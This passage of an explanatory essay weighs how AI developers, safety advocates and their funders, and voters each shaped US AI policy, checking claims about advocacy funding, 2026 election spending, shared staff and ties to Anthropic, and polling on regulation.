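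The Future of Life Institute never got the pause it asked for in March 2023. One of its founders, Max Tegmark, took part in Schumer's forums. In 2026 the institute used evidence from Anthropic, a developer, to argue that developers should not be left to regulate themselves. *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026) includes the institute's response to news that the White House might test models before release. The institute called Anthropic's Mythos model "a wakeup call" and the testing plan an admission that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate". Advocates had wanted such testing for years, but the Trump administration considered it only after Anthropic showed Mythos to officials.

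Americans for Responsible Innovation works more like a conventional lobby. Its president, the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, campaigned in 2025 against a federal moratorium on state AI laws. He also helps lead Public First Action, which Anthropic funds.

### Checking the "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In a November 2025 post, Sacks claimed that a billion dollars from a few donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on Weiss-Blatt, who has spent years mapping groups concerned about human extinction and tracing much of their money to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. The donors include Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who lost his fortune when his exchange, FTX, collapsed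 three years before Sacks's post.

The $1 billion total is roughly right. Weiss-Blatt's first estimate, in the Techdirt article, was half a billion dollars since 2014, compiled from funders' websites and public lists of grants. In a later post, reproduced on *Test Information Space*, she added $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, which brought the total above $1 billion. Most of the $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency by Buterin in 2021, and the institute has not necessarily spent it on persuading anyone.

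Later grants have probably taken the total past a billion even without Buterin's gift. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on best guesses, puts AI safety grants from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) at $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026.

Two other figures are less plausible. According to the Techdirt article, Elon Musk provided nearly 90 percent of the Future of Life Institute's funds. If $665 million came from other people, he would have had to give about $6 billion. A New York Post article reposted on bubbles.town repeats a claim by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, that the donor network has spent $5.9 billion. Even $400 million a year from Coefficient since 2014 would total less than that, so the figure probably includes grants for other causes, such as global health.

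Sacks is least convincing about what the money bought. Open Philanthropy has paid for a good deal of technical research, some of it at OpenAI and Anthropic. As proof of "propaganda money", he cited an Ipsos poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. But the American share was up from 35 percent in an Ipsos survey from before ChatGPT's release, so Americans had become slightly more favourable to AI while the grants were growing.

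A claim about behind-the-scenes influence would have been stronger. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy and posts as lukeprog, wrote that the most concrete progress on worst-case risks came from dozens of people working for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". He cited the chip export controls and the government safety institutes as examples, and thought "splashy public communications" mattered much less. His employer funded this kind of work, so he may be overstating its importance. Still, the RAND drafts and the chip controls look much more like the work he describes than like the results of a publicity campaign.

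### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Comparisons of the two sides' money depend on what is counted. Lazzaro reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Weiss-Blatt's half-billion dollars, spread over about ten years, averages $50 million a year. Coefficient's $400 million in 2025 was three times the total for AI lobbying that year, which was a record. But a grant to study how neural networks work doesn't fund lobbying, and Amazon's lobbyists also work on taxes and warehouses. Counting registered lobbyists who work on AI is fairer, and corporations and their trade groups hired most of them.

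Election spending is easier to compare. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections), supports candidates who favour lighter regulation. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported that the network planned to spend $125 million that year. Its donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen gave $12.5 million on one day in February, according to a running tally by Citation Needed.

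Public First Action, on the other side, had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to a news article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. Anthropic gave $20 million of this and is the only donor the group has disclosed, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). So the public can't tell how much of the rest came from people with shares in AI companies. Fortune (2026) used a broader count of all the groups on each side.

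| Count of 2026 election spending | For lighter regulation | For safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune, late June, all groups | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| Rep. Lieu's office, to the end of June, main network on each side | More than $24 million | $20 million |
| Citation Needed, later running tally, main network on each side | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |

The safety side was a sizeable opponent, at least in the primaries. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on them, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. These figures come from The Intercept's analysis of federal filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

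Leading the Future then held back, spending $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and keeping $34 million in hand. Only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to a bipartisan backlash. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But the election shifted power in Washington anyway, and many of those candidates might have lost even if AI companies had not backed them.

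This spending is weak evidence of what officials believe, because a legislator who has seen $21 million spent on one primary may vote differently on AI even if their views haven't changed.

### Shared money, shared staff and open hostility

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021. His grant-maker was then the main funder of CSET, whose staff had proposed the chip controls. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts that funding at $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Matheny, who founded CSET, joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown, where CSET is based, paid Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

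Matheny went on to RAND and also became one of the trustees who help oversee Anthropic. Cruz's letter of September 2024 treats him as a current trustee, but Anthropic says he stepped down in December 2023. He was a trustee when Biden signed the executive order. His tie to Anthropic also makes him less useful as independent support for Dario Amodei's July 2023 warning about biology. Anthropic announced him as a trustee two months after that warning, so senators who treated the two men's warnings as separate were relying on people with close ties. However, Matheny had worked on biological threats long before Anthropic existed and had little need to learn about them from the company.

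The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) names Tallinn, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, as another early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes Open Philanthropy as an early backer of OpenAI. Blumenthal's fellow went from OpenAI to a Senate office and was paid by a safety funder, so the fellow's influence could reasonably count as a developer's or an advocate's.

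Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The dates support him on the most important point, since he and his colleagues published their case for restricting chips in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and so can't have designed it as a favour to the company.

In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits personally, but the charity can give away more if Anthropic does well. According to The Next Web, safety funding in general increasingly depends on wealth from a handful of AI companies. The funder bulletin's list includes the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, with an expected $250 million for 2026.

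Many advocates nonetheless want policies that would damage these companies, as the Future of Life Institute's proposed pause would have done. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to shut down every large training run, which would put Anthropic out of business. Sacks and others say the network promotes regulation that favours Anthropic. That may be true of reporting rules that Anthropic can easily afford, but it doesn't explain why some advocates demand a shutdown.

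### A fear older than the companies

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in December 2024 that the AI industry did not invent the idea of extinction risk to sell its products. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI was founded. Lovely reasoned that if such talk were good for business, the heads of the richest technology companies would do the most of it. But apart from Elon Musk, they dismissed the danger, among them Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Altman himself sounded more cheerful as OpenAI grew.

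People from the field agree that concern about AI risk is not new. *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* is by someone who had been close to the centre of the field since at least 2009. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the concerns "go back decades", according to the record on openparliament.ca, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control.

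Lovely is clearly right about where the idea came from. His argument from the behaviour of rich companies is less secure, because frightening talk might embarrass a firm worth a trillion dollars but help a young one looking for its first few billion. A company can also exploit a fear that it didn't invent. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did take the worry from the circles the advocates belong to, and then repeated it to officials with the authority of people who build the technology. This reverses part of the usual story, in which developers made up a danger and advocates spread it.

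### What voters wanted

Voters were worried about AI before most officials said much about it. The Pew Research Center, which has no stake in AI policy, found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was 50 percent in June 2025. The rise followed both the release of ChatGPT and the two open letters, so the timing can't separate their effects. Concern did not rise further even though the advocates' funding kept increasing, which again counts against Sacks.

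Support for regulation is broad, but the size of the majority depends on the question. Kahn reports that in a poll of Republican voters published by the Future of Life Institute in May 2026, 79 percent wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block those that threaten national security. The institute was campaigning for these policies, and respondents can easily favour safety when a question mentions no drawbacks.

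A 2025 Gallup poll found that 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt founded, sponsored the poll. The result deserves more trust because the group wants America to beat China in AI and so had little reason to hope for that answer.

Most voters do not seem worried about what advocates fear most. Kahn lists voters' concerns as jobs, education, children's mental health and nearby data centres. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that people's fears were mostly "not the ones the billionaires talk about". Voters may still have got some of their worry about jobs from developers, since Amodei's prediction of mass unemployment was widely covered.

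The White House didn't simply follow public opinion. In the week that President Trump cancelled the signing of his AI order, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to have powerful models tested and approved before release, which the conservative group Humans First organised. Trump instead signed an order setting up a voluntary scheme, which CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes as at odds with most of the country.

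### Telling the three apart

An official who has heard the same warning from a developer, an advocate and a constituent may not know which one influenced their sense of urgency. The table lists evidence that would help an outsider determine this.

| Evidence | Developers | Advocates | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official fears | Abilities described in private briefings, with a company's own dates | Loss of control or extinction, in wording from a group's paper or draft | Jobs, children, electricity bills |
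| When the concern began | After a briefing or a new model | After a fellow or adviser arrived, perhaps before any contact with companies | After local complaints or a change in the polls |
| What happens when companies sound calmer | Concern falls | Concern persists | Concern persists while voters' does |
| Documents | Briefing papers, visitor records | Drafts, comments on bills, emails with staff | Constituents' letters, campaign polling |

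By these tests, people around CSET influenced the chip controls of 2022 more than private company briefings did, though those people had read OpenAI's published research. Anthropic contributed more to the White House's alarm in April 2026 than advocates and voters did, because they had been asking for model testing all along and officials reconsidered it within weeks of learning about Mythos. It is harder to tell who influenced Blumenthal most, because his remarks in July 2023 followed Amodei's testimony closely, but his fellow, a former OpenAI employee funded by an advocate, may have helped write them if the fellowship had already begun.

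Researchers could partly control for prior interest by comparing Senate and House offices that hosted a Horizon fellow with offices that asked for one and didn't get one. With only fifteen host offices, they could detect only a very large effect. The drafts of Biden's order would be more informative, particularly any that show which sentences came from RAND and what officials had written before. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting his White House's papers in January 2030, though he may keep confidential advice closed for up to twelve years after leaving office.
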